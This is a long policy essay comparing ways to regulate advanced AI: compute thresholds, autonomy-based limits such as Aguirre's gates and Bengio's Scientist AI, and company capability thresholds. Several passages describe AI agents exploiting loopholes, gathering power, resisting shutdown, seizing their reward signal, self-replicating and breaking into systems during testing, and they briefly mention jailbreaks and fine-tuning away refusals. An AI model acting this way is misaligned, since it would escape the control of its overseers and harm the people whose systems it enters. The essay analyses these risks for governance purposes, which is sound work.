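Advocates often point to uranium when told that a number like 10²⁴ is arbitrary. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares training a model to enriching uranium, because both are long industrial processes that turn a hard-to-make input into something more potent. About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. *Nuclear Phenomenology* (2009), a paper for school teachers, puts the share at 2 to 4% for reactor fuel and 95% for a bomb. Enrichment raises the share gradually, with no natural break between peaceful and military uranium, but international rules still set a cut-off at 20%, above which uranium counts as highly enriched.

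The comparison is a fairly good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, since governments have long accepted a chosen point on a continuous scale. But the 20% line also has a physical basis. The amount of uranium a bomb needs rises steeply as enrichment falls, so physicists can explain roughly why material below the line is a poor choice for a weapon. No one can yet give a comparable reason for 10²⁴ or 10²⁶.

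The two scales also differ in how much work remains above the line. *An elementary method to determine the critical mass of a sphere* (2025), a physics teaching paper, puts uranium at 20% already about halfway to weapons grade in separation stages. The remaining stages handle about 25 times less material. A plant that took a year to make a tonne of 20% uranium could, in ideal conditions, turn it into about 200 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in about two weeks. Training compute works the other way, because a run that stops at 10²⁴ has used 1% of the compute of a run to 10²⁶. Measured in compute alone, the step from the permitted side to the forbidden side is long, but most objections to compute thresholds amount to saying that a developer could take a shorter route.

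Inspectors can also measure a sample of uranium, but they cannot determine training compute from a finished model and have to reconstruct it from records of the run. Unlike uranium, a model can be copied. Sastry and colleagues warn that if a developer publishes a model's weights, a person with moderate expertise can skip the expensive training entirely.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

Existing laws use compute to decide which models deserve attention. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The provider may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold. Ord (2025) points out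 in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the EU's AI Office may also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of what it can do, whatever its training compute.

The United States has no federal threshold in force. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that used the same number, but the state's 2025 law, SB 53, uses 10²⁶ together with company revenue to decide which firms must publish safety information. Lawmakers in New York and Illinois also chose 10²⁶.

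None of these rules stops a developer from training a model. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing. Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds should be used this way. They call the threshold an initial filter, which regulators use to choose which models to examine, while closer tests determine which safeguards each model needs. They would let regulators impose precautions based on compute alone, as long as regulators could lift any that proved unnecessary.

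### MIRI's proposed ban

Scher and colleagues use the same quantity very differently, in a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code, data and estimated compute in advance, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² would be unrestricted. The treaty would also ban more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model that existed when it took effect.

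To make these numbers enforceable, countries would have to move every group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s running near capacity would take about a week to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a person with a small private cluster could reach the monitored band but could not reach the banned one in any practical time. Scher and colleagues admit that finding every such cluster would be difficult. The treaty's technical body could exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10²⁴. Its director could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days the change would need the governing council's approval.

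The line is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would ban training its successors at the same scale. Scher and colleagues compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped dozens of large warships. They describe their numbers as best guesses, and others have guessed very differently. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would place a ban anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Some of this spread arises because the proposals have different purposes, but much of it arises because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous.

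Heim and Koessler's advice is hard to apply to a ban. A filter works because somebody examines what it catches, but under a ban there is no model to examine. If the ban blocks a harmless model, people lose its benefits and never learn that it was harmless. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think setting the line too high could lead to human extinction. They also argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people run it, which requires much more invasive monitoring than controlling training does. Whether a ban is worth its drawbacks depends mostly on how likely one thinks catastrophe is. It also depends on whether compute will keep tracking ability, which critics question for several reasons.

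### Longer thinking by smaller models

Running a trained model is called *inference*. *Inference scaling* means getting better answers by using more computation at this stage, for example by having the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers or make many attempts at the same problem.

Ord thinks that using more inference threatens training thresholds. He cites research suggesting that ten times more inference on a task can help as much as three to ten times more *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times more inference. Few people could pay for this on every question, but someone might for one or two hard problems. An increase of that size is plausible, since OpenAI's o3 model could use 10,000 times as much computation on a task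 as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

Ord does not conclude that regulators should drop thresholds. Inference scaling tends to hit plateaus beyond which extra computation adds nothing. Larger models also benefit from inference scaling, so the most capable systems will probably still be those that took a lot of training. He suggests that regulators test models with generous inference budgets, and notes that the EU's code of practice already tells developers to take inference into account. He also considers a lower threshold for models specially trained in long reasoning, but thinks it would blur the simple line that makes compute thresholds attractive.

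Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the argument against published results on four benchmarks, which cover graduate-level science, competition mathematics, very hard questions from many fields, and reasoning over long documents. He was on a MIRI fellowship, so he was examining his host's own proposal. He grouped the results by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the models produced and averaged the ten best scores in each group. He then repeated this with the models grouped by training compute.

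Extra tokens raised scores by less and less until the scores levelled off. This held for models from every half-year he examined, although newer models' scores usually levelled off at higher token counts. At any given number of tokens, models with more training compute scored higher.

He also estimated how much inference it takes to make up for less training. To score 70% on the science benchmark, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, against 111,300 for the others. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, but 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. The 1.4 appears to be a slip, since his appendix gives this same comparison as its source. His conclusion still holds, because both figures fall within an earlier estimate of one to two orders of magnitude, but the corrected figure means that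 replacing training takes less inference than his summary suggests. If the 14-fold rate held from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, the smaller model would need about 3,000 times more inference, which is less than Ord's 10,000. However, this extrapolates a long way from one score on one benchmark, and the plateaus suggest that a small model would stop improving well before that point.

Another of Ruiloba Portilla's comparisons supports the thresholds. OpenAI released two open-weight models on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger used about nine times as much training compute and scored higher on every benchmark. On a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller model, though the smaller one gained more on a test of customer-service tasks. Ruiloba Portilla suspects that long, hard tasks favour large models. If so, then for the tasks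 that worry people most, extra inference is a poor substitute for training. But two models are weak evidence for a general rule.

The study's main weakness is a shortage of data. Most companies do not publish their training compute, so he relied on estimates, and sorting by compute, tokens and date together left few results in each group. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and science, where answers are easy to check. He also did not study repeated sampling, in which a user collects many answers and keeps the best, as a person with a single hard problem and a large budget probably would. The study is therefore decent evidence that training compute still matters in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence about the rare, expensive use that Ord described.

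### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, cites DeepSeek-R1 as proof that a model below the line can match one at the frontier. Training it took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, yet it matched the performance OpenAI reported for o1. This shows that the EU's presumption can miss a model as good as a leading one. But DeepSeek also trained R1 with a good deal of reinforcement learning, so the example does not show that inference alone closed the gap.

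In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Its importance has grown quickly. Staff from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and from Google DeepMind's policy team estimate that pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its Act. They compare GPT-4o with o1, which they believe OpenAI built from it with additional training that used less than 10% as much compute as the pretraining. The score on the graduate science benchmark rose from 48% to 77%, and on hard mathematics problems from 50% to 95%. They argue that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. However, some of the gain came from o1 thinking longer before it answered, and OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to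 train either model.

A threshold that counts every operation equally therefore understates the capabilities of such models. One response is to count later training as well. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised against this because later training usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. That reason no longer holds. According to Epoch AI, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, and Ord cites a report that xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pretraining. The preamble to the EU's Act already counts later training, along with the generation of artificial training data.

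MIRI's separate limit on further training of existing models is a stronger version of the same reply. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for an experimental version of R1 used roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of the compute of the base model's pretraining and six times what the treaty would allow. A lower limit for later training makes sense if each operation there adds more ability than an operation in pretraining, but the right ratio between the two limits is unknown and may change. Ord thinks that Grok 4 gained little from its huge amount of reinforcement learning, which suggests that this method also brings diminishing returns.

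### Algorithmic efficiency

Better training methods raise a slower and more general problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continues, a level that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Developers could then build more capable models every year without crossing a fixed threshold.

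Heim and Koessler reply that the change is gradual, so regulators can keep lowering the threshold. Epoch AI's writers agree that regular updates would be enough if only pretraining were improving, but they doubt that is the case. If a rule only triggers duties, lowering its threshold mostly means that more firms have paperwork to do. A ban becomes harder to enforce with each reduction, because smaller clusters can reach the new threshold and inspectors struggle to find them. Sixteen H100s would need two years to train a model at MIRI's limit today. After two more years of pretraining progress, they could train an equally capable model in about 80 days.

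Progress may also come in jumps. The *transformer*, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. Regulators who update a threshold on a schedule would have no warning of another such jump.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban the research too. Their treaty would prohibit work that makes general AI more capable for the same compute. Developers training in the monitored band could use only methods on an approved list. The authorities would watch for secret work through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but that this restriction is necessary.

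That may well be right given their aims, but it changes the kind of line they are proposing. Compute was attractive because an inspector could count it. To enforce a research ban, somebody would have to decide whether a new way to choose training data or save memory counts as forbidden progress towards general AI. Much of that work also makes permitted models cheaper. A compute ban meant to last for decades therefore depends on a second line, between acceptable and unacceptable ideas, which is far harder to draw.

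### Distillation

A developer can also train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", which is called *distillation*. The student learns more per unit of computation than it would from ordinary text. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training compute. Meta trained its mid-sized and small Llama 4 models partly in this way. Developers can also have a strong model write training material for a weaker one, as Microsoft did for phi-4. Epoch AI notes that regulators usually count only the student's own training, although most of what the student learns comes from the teacher.

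Counting the teacher's training compute as well only partly solves the problem, because a developer that uses somebody else's model as the teacher may not know how much compute that model took. Caparelli Piochi suggests requiring developers to disclose where a model's abilities came from. A ban has an advantage here, because a treaty that prevented larger teachers would also limit their students. But Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025, many of them with published weights. Developers could keep using those as teachers after a ban took effect, though inspectors would at least see the training data for runs in the monitored band.

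Ord describes a more worrying variant that needs no larger teacher. A developer gives a model extra inference so that it performs better, trains a new version to produce the same answers without the extra inference, and repeats the process. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. In each round the program played 25,000 games against itself while searching many moves ahead, and then learned to choose similar moves without the search. After 36 hours it had surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it played at a professional level even without searching ahead.

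It isn't clear that language models could improve in this way. Go has an unambiguous winner, while most useful tasks do not, and in October 2025 Ord noted that no laboratory was known to have succeeded with the method. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for it are improving. Developers increasingly train smaller models on more text than the standard formula recommends, which makes the models cheaper to run. The cost of getting a given score on a common set of tests has fallen by a median factor of about 73 a year, though his estimates of that rate vary enormously with the method of averaging. Companies also want cheaper inference to serve their customers, so the trend is little evidence of whether anyone is running such a loop. If someone were, a regulator would see the rise in total compute only by counting all the inference behind the new training data, not just the final training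 run.

### More models above a fixed line

The objections so far are reasons to lower the threshold, but the growing number of large models is a reason to raise it. The compute used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year, and computation keeps getting cheaper, so any fixed threshold will eventually cover ordinary products. A rule written for a handful of leading companies then applies to many that pose no unusual danger, and regulators must divide their attention among them all.

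Heim and Koessler accept this and list reasons to move the line in each direction. Better methods and a growing number of malicious users are reasons to lower the threshold. Evidence that models of a certain size are safe is a reason to raise it, as are better defences in the rest of society. Pistillo and colleagues also want a threshold to come with a procedure for changing it.

However, a procedure for changing the line does not settle whether regulators should raise or lower it. Fifty new models might pass 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. If models of that size have become routine and harmless, regulators should raise the line. If better methods have made each of them as capable as the largest earlier models, and that level was already worrying, regulators should lower the line or assign many more staff to checking. The FLOP figures are the same in both cases, so regulators have to test what the models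 can do, which a compute threshold was supposed to spare them at the start.

This problem is more serious for a trigger than for a ban. A ban prevents new models above the line, so their number stops growing and Scher and colleagues do not need to know which models of a forbidden size are safe. Their difficulty is with the 50 to 100 such models that already exist. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using the ones with public weights, so the treaty limits further training instead.

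### What the line separates

A compute threshold would treat a model trained on novels and newspapers the same as one trained on virology papers and the source code of computer viruses, if each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It would also miss a small, specialised model that helps to design toxins, since such a model may need only a tiny fraction of the compute of a large language model. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that thresholds can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones, and they leave the smaller models partly to other rules. A threshold also doesn't account for scaffolding, the software built around a trained model. Writers at Epoch AI cite Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as a case where tools added a good deal of ability with no extra training.

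A high FLOP count is good evidence that a model can do many things well. If dangerous abilities come with general ability, as Manheim believed, a compute threshold will cover the dangerous models along with many useful ones that are nearly the same. If they do not, it will cover the wrong models. In either case, the threshold sorts models by their probable general ability and does not identify which are dangerous. It is more like a rule about the size of a laboratory than like germline law, which forbids a single act.

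## The view that the line can be drawn at autonomy

Under a compute threshold, every very capable general model counts as a possible danger. Some researchers think this is far too broad, because a model that only answers questions can contain a great deal of knowledge about every subject while leaving each decision to a person. They would draw the line where a capable, general system also begins to act by itself. They agree with sceptics that AI is a general-purpose technology whose skills can be used for good or harm. But they think the worst dangers require capability, generality and autonomy together, and that societies could do without systems that combine all three.

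### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He sorts AI systems by three properties.

- *Autonomy*. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or take complex actions in the world without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify.
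- *Generality*. A system is strong in generality if it is general-purpose and can also learn new tasks. GPT-4 qualifies.
- *Intelligence*. A system is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, qualifies.

A system with only two of these properties has a limit that people can rely on. A self-driving car might drive better than any person, but it won't attempt anything else. A general assistant of modest ability can answer email unsupervised, but it would probably botch an elaborate plan, including a harmful one. An expert system that only answers questions needs a person to carry out its suggestions.

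Aguirre uses the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system that is strong in all three properties. To illustrate the danger, he describes a crime syndicate that could use such a system to hack, impersonate and blackmail thousands of victims at once while thinking up new schemes. He wrote in March 2025 that only people had so far combined the three properties, which is why a machine that did so could replace them.

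He doesn't claim that everything else is safe. He compares a chainsaw, which is dangerous in the wrong hands, with a pet tiger, which is dangerous by nature. He would also give extra scrutiny to an expert system for virology, even if it were narrow and passive. This is an exception to his scheme, because the danger comes from the system's expertise.

Engineers already have ways to limit each property. They can run an agent in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that keeps its actions from reaching outside systems. They can make a model less general by suppressing its knowledge of a dangerous field. They can also give a job to a weaker model, since many chatbot requests are simple. None of these methods is fully reliable, and a developer who restricts a system may lose customers to one who does not.

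### Aguirre's gates

Aguirre wants governments to close two "gates", one before AGI and one before *superintelligence*, meaning AI far beyond the combined ability of human experts. He thinks nobody could control a superintelligence, so the rule against it should be as easy to check as possible. He proposes two hard caps. No model's output could draw on more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, and no system could run at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The online version of the chapter, *How to not build AGI*, keeps both figures. He treats them as starting points that governments could adjust.

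Aguirre's cap on total computation counts every computation that could have changed the output, including generating artificial training data, training the teacher of a distilled model, and producing the answer itself. A developer therefore could not get under the cap by distilling a larger model or by running a small one for a very long time. The drawback is that an inspector would need records for every model in the chain.

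The cap on speed is meant for systems that become dangerous by working much faster than people. It would let one system run about 100,000 H100 chips at top speed. Aguirre estimates that a model like the original GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to handle text as fast as a person does, so at the cap it could work 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a person.

Models that reason at length need far more computation. By his estimate, OpenAI's o3 spent 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on a puzzle that takes a competent person 10 to 100 seconds, so o3 would need the whole allowance to keep pace with one person. The same cap is therefore strict for reasoning models and very loose for models that use less computation, and it would loosen further as developers reduced the computation that reasoning requires.

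Aguirre concedes that unless governments set these caps quite low, they would probably not prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. For AGI he relies first on liability law. Ordinarily, an injured person must show that a company was at fault. Under *strict liability*, which courts apply to explosives and wild animals, the company pays even if it was careful. Aguirre would make every company involved in a highly autonomous, general and intelligent system strictly liable for the harm it causes, and would make executives personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to the ordinary rules by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, uses no more than a tenth of the computation the caps allow, or comes with a strong guarantee of safety.

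A legislature could clarify liability quickly, because developers are already liable for damage they cause. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong tool for the largest risks, and he would add licensing as soon as governments could set it up.

| Tier | Systems in it | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
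| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the use; perhaps an approved safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guarantees of bounded risk and human control, with an off-switch nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either cap | Forbidden until an international agreement lifts the cap | Forbidden until an international agreement lifts the cap |

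A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. Aguirre describes his scheme as a prohibition on full AGI, but under the third tier developers could lawfully build it if they guaranteed that people can control the system. Nobody currently knows how to do that, so the requirement would work as a ban unless the science improved. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to persuade a regulator that its system lacks a dangerous property, whereas under MIRI's proposed treaty an inspector has to establish how much computation a developer used.

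### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, would draw the line even more sharply. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a very intelligent system that pursues no goals, which they call a *Scientist AI*.

Bengio and colleagues trace the risk of losing control to the pursuit of goals. A developer can't specify a goal without leaving loopholes, just as legislators can't write a law without them, and a capable agent has an incentive to exploit them. An agent may also learn a goal that only resembles the intended one and behave well in every test, so the difference appears only after release. Whatever its goal, an agent is more likely to succeed if it gathers power and keeps people from switching it off. If its goal is a high score from its trainers, its best strategy may be to seize control of the scoring.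 They argue that a system built only to understand the world would have none of these incentives.

Scientist AI would have two parts. One, the world model, would generate theories that could explain the available data and estimate how probable each theory is. The other, the inference machine, would answer questions by weighing the theories. Suppose two theories about a new drug fit the data. The system gives the first a probability of 70%, and on that theory 10% of patients would suffer liver damage. It gives the second 30%, and on that theory 60% would. The chance that a given patient suffers damage is then

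0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25, or 25%.

Current language models learn largely by imitating human writing and earning people's approval, both of which can teach them to assert falsehoods. Scientist AI would learn to report probabilities, including how much to trust its own answers. Bengio and colleagues expect it to help scientists, support safer research on more powerful AI, and act as a guardrail on agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance were too high. A cautious guardrail could use the highest estimate from any plausible theory, which is 60% in the drug example, instead of the average.

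Even a system that only makes predictions can change the world. For example, if people trust its election forecast, the forecast may shift votes. A system that scored better when its forecasts came true could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts, and would then be pursuing a goal. Bengio and colleagues would therefore fix a training objective that doesn't depend on real-world events. They would also ask the system for predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence.

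*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) formalises part of this plan. Training may penalise the predictor for giving the wrong probabilities, but never for what happens after people act on its predictions. The paper expresses this as *consequence-invariance*. A predictor Q has this property if its predictions stay the same (Q = σQ) under every σ in a set of transformations that shuffle the consequences of using it. The paper proves that the ideal honest predictor is consequence-invariant, and uses the property to support a bound on the harm that the predictor can cause.

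The property does not make a predictor accurate, since a predictor that gives the same answer to every question also has it. The proof also concerns the ideal that training aims at, which a real network only approximates. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computation brings the network closer to that ideal, which would make their system safer as it grew. Their 2025 paper is a research plan, so that claim still needs to be tested on a large model.

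### Lines at named abilities

Regulators could also forbid particular abilities and allow other autonomous systems. Aguirre would rule out systems that replicate themselves, that are designed to escape confinement, or that improve themselves without human involvement. Such a narrow rule gives up less than his gates would, and it is easier to explain.

Self-replication looks like the best place to draw the line, but it takes only ordinary skills. An agent replicates if it copies its model's weights to another computer and starts running there. Hardly any customer wants this, and a rule against it fits in one sentence. To replicate, the agent has to get access to a machine, by paying or breaking in, and then copy large files and install software, which system administrators do every day.

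A developer can't remove a model's ability to replicate itself without damaging useful abilities, although a government can still forbid self-replication. Air and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that models can already replicate themselves. A company that guards its weights well can stop its own model from copying them, but nobody can guard the weights of an open-weight model.

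Drawing the line at automated AI research is more contested. Once AI systems do AI research as well as people, Aguirre expects each generation to help build the next faster than anyone can check the results. He thinks runaway growth in ability would then be likely. Companies would lose a great deal if such research were forbidden, because faster research is one of the things they most want from AI. The research is also hard for outsiders to detect, since developers use their best models internally before they release them.

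Drawing the line at autonomous cyber operations would separate a model that helps a person find a flaw from an agent that carries out a whole intrusion. This line is clearer than one between finding flaws and exploiting them, because it depends on how much a person does. But companies hire testers to break into their systems, and an agent that does this with permission takes the same steps as a criminal's agent. The difference is whether the agent has permission, which can't be determined from its abilities.

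### How companies use capability thresholds

Companies have put lines of this kind into their policies as *capability thresholds*, which are stated levels of a dangerous ability that trigger safeguards or a halt. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities written with input from more than 100 specialists, notes that developers often define such thresholds by testing the model. Its example is a model that could substantially help people carry out cyberattacks, which a developer might judge an unacceptable risk. It also warns that simple choices in test design can greatly change the results.

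The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyber abilities. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. One way for a model to be Critical is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development as well. The Critical level is therefore based partly on autonomy, though it also requires great skill.

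OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution at the High level in February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. Seven months later, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI began releasing a restricted version within days, so reaching the Critical level changed the conditions of release but did not prevent it.

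The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set its AI research threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically speed up progress in AI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. By early October 2026, Anthropic had not publicly declared that any model had reached its AI research threshold.

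These thresholds show that a company can name a dangerous ability and test for it. They are much weaker evidence that anyone will forgo it, since a company can change a threshold it set itself, and competition gives it a reason to. Aguirre would answer that this is why he wants governments to enforce the limit.

### Do tools stay tools?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a line between tools and agents will not hold. One of his reasons is that a company that requires a person to approve each step an AI takes will lose business to one that doesn't. For example, if repairing a program takes 200 small steps and a person needs half a minute to approve each one, the approvals alone take 100 minutes, while an agent that needs no approval might finish in ten.

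Gwern also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose actions can choose what to study next, which calculation to run, when to look something up and how long to keep working on a problem. Each of these choices improves its answers. Much of the recent improvement in models, even when they only answer questions, came from reinforcement learning, which supports his argument.

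Aguirre can accept nearly all of this. Gwern predicts what competition will produce if nobody intervenes, and Aguirre wants governments to intervene for that reason. Strict liability would make the agent in the example more expensive to sell, perhaps by enough to offset the cost of the human approvals. Bengio and colleagues also deny that good science requires an agent. Their system could use its probabilities to work out which experiment would be most informative, and people could then decide whether to run it. That answers Gwern's point about learning wherever a calculation can determine what to learn, but it doesn't remove the commercial pressure.

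A rule also has to work even when a user buys a tool and builds an agent from it. The user only has to write scaffolding, a short program that calls the model in a loop, and does not need access to the model's weights.

Early agents built this way often failed because mistakes accumulate over a long task. Aguirre points out that a system must get each step right about 97% of the time to complete a 20-step task even half the time. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that any one of them ruins the task. On those assumptions, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 12% of its tasks, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 82%. So a developer that only makes a model's single answers more accurate may also make it a much better agent, without adding anything that an inspector would recognise as autonomy.

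Aguirre anticipates this by counting a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. If his definition depended only on how people currently use a system, a user could change whether it counted as autonomous in an afternoon. His exemption for passive systems likewise covers only those that would remain very limited after modest modification. This closes the loophole but weakens the distinction. In 2025 he could list GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy, partly because it worked badly when run in a loop. A model with expert ability across many fields works much better in a loop, so it would probably count as autonomous even if its developer sold it only as a chatbot.

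Aguirre acknowledges that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be poor at long-term planning, or building systems that avoid questions about what to do. He leaves open the technical question of whether a model could keep its other skills under such training.

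Scientist AI has the same problem in a purer form. Suppose a user lists ten possible actions and asks how likely each is to bring about some result. A short program can pick the action with the highest probability, carry it out, describe the new situation and ask again. The predictor still has no goals, but together with the program it forms an agent whose goal is whatever result the user chose. If the predictor is as good as its designers hope, the agent could be formidable.

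Bengio and colleagues' partial answer is to have a second copy of the system withhold any answer from the first that would influence the world in harmful ways. This works while a responsible company runs the system and keeps the weights, but anyone else who had the weights could run the system without the second copy. The proposal is therefore best understood as protection against a system that develops its own aims, while protection against people who give it harmful aims has to come from control over who uses the system and how.

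A rule about deployment avoids some of this trouble. Governments could leave the model alone and restrict what people connect it to, for example by requiring human approval before an agent spends money or changes an outside system. Germline law works in the same way. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can see the model's tool requests and could enforce such a rule, but when people run models themselves, nobody else can see those requests.

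### How much autonomy is too much

Autonomy comes in degrees, and in AI research the degree can change quickly. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Anthropic counts as led by Claude. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so they are not independent.

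Even if the ratings are only roughly right, the share rose at least 26-fold in six months. Anthropic did not announce during that time that any model had crossed its AI research threshold. A regulator who had set the limit at 10% or 25% would have had to act within months, and would have had little reason to choose one number over the other. The rule would also depend on what counts as leading. If Claude proposes an experiment, runs it and writes up the results, and a person spends five minutes approving the plan, the work is still supervised, but not in a way that would reassure Aguirre.

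Supporters of this view can reply that governments often choose a point on a continuous scale, as they did with enriched uranium. The rule could also be based on something less gradual than a share of work. For example, it might require a person to approve every change to the next model's training, or forbid any system to start a large training run by itself. An auditor could check whether a person had the authority to refuse and used it. This seems a better line than a percentage, although tired or hurried people can approve things without reading them, and the record would look the same as if they had read them.

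### Thresholds discovered after training

A company can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. In August 2026, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had reached the Critical level. It confirmed the level in September. By the time a company can test a model against a threshold, it has already spent the money to build it, and someone could steal the weights. Aguirre considers it dangerous to build a system first and judge it afterwards, because the developer will be under enormous pressure to use it.

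A line drawn at release can also come too late, because a developer has to run an agent to test it. In 2026, agents that companies were still testing broke into the systems of real organisations.

A developer can narrow the gap by testing a model repeatedly during training, keeping early versions in a secure sandbox, and extrapolating from smaller models. OpenAI's rule that a Critical model needs safeguards during development is a step in this direction. But each method depends on noticing the ability soon after it appears, and an agent could do damage before then if the sandbox had a flaw.

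Aguirre would require permission earlier. In his third tier, a developer needs approval of its safety plan before it trains a system strong in all three properties. To apply the rule, a regulator must predict how autonomous and intelligent an unbuilt model will be. The developer's intentions are only a limited guide, because a user can add a loop later. The best available predictor of general ability is the amount of training computation, though critics have found weaknesses in it. This is another reason Aguirre needs his caps on computation, which are the only part of his scheme that can stop a training run without anyone judging what kind of system it will produce.

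## The view that dangerous knowledge can be kept out of a general model

The limits on compute and autonomy apply to a whole model. Some researchers would instead accept large general-purpose models, even ones that people turn into agents, and try to keep a small body of dangerous knowledge out of them. Such a model might write software and help with a biology course but contain very little knowledge of how to make a virus spread more easily.

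Companies already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refuses still holds the dangerous knowledge in its weights. Users sometimes extract it with a cleverly worded request, called a *jailbreak*. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are even harder to protect, because a new owner can retrain the model until it stops refusing and the developer cannot recall the copies. Neither method would work if the model had never held the knowledge.

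Developers have three ways to try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. They can make a finished model forget it (*unlearning*), take dangerous text out of the training data (*data filtering*), or confine what the model learns from such text to a part of the network that they can later delete (*gradient routing*).

### Unlearning

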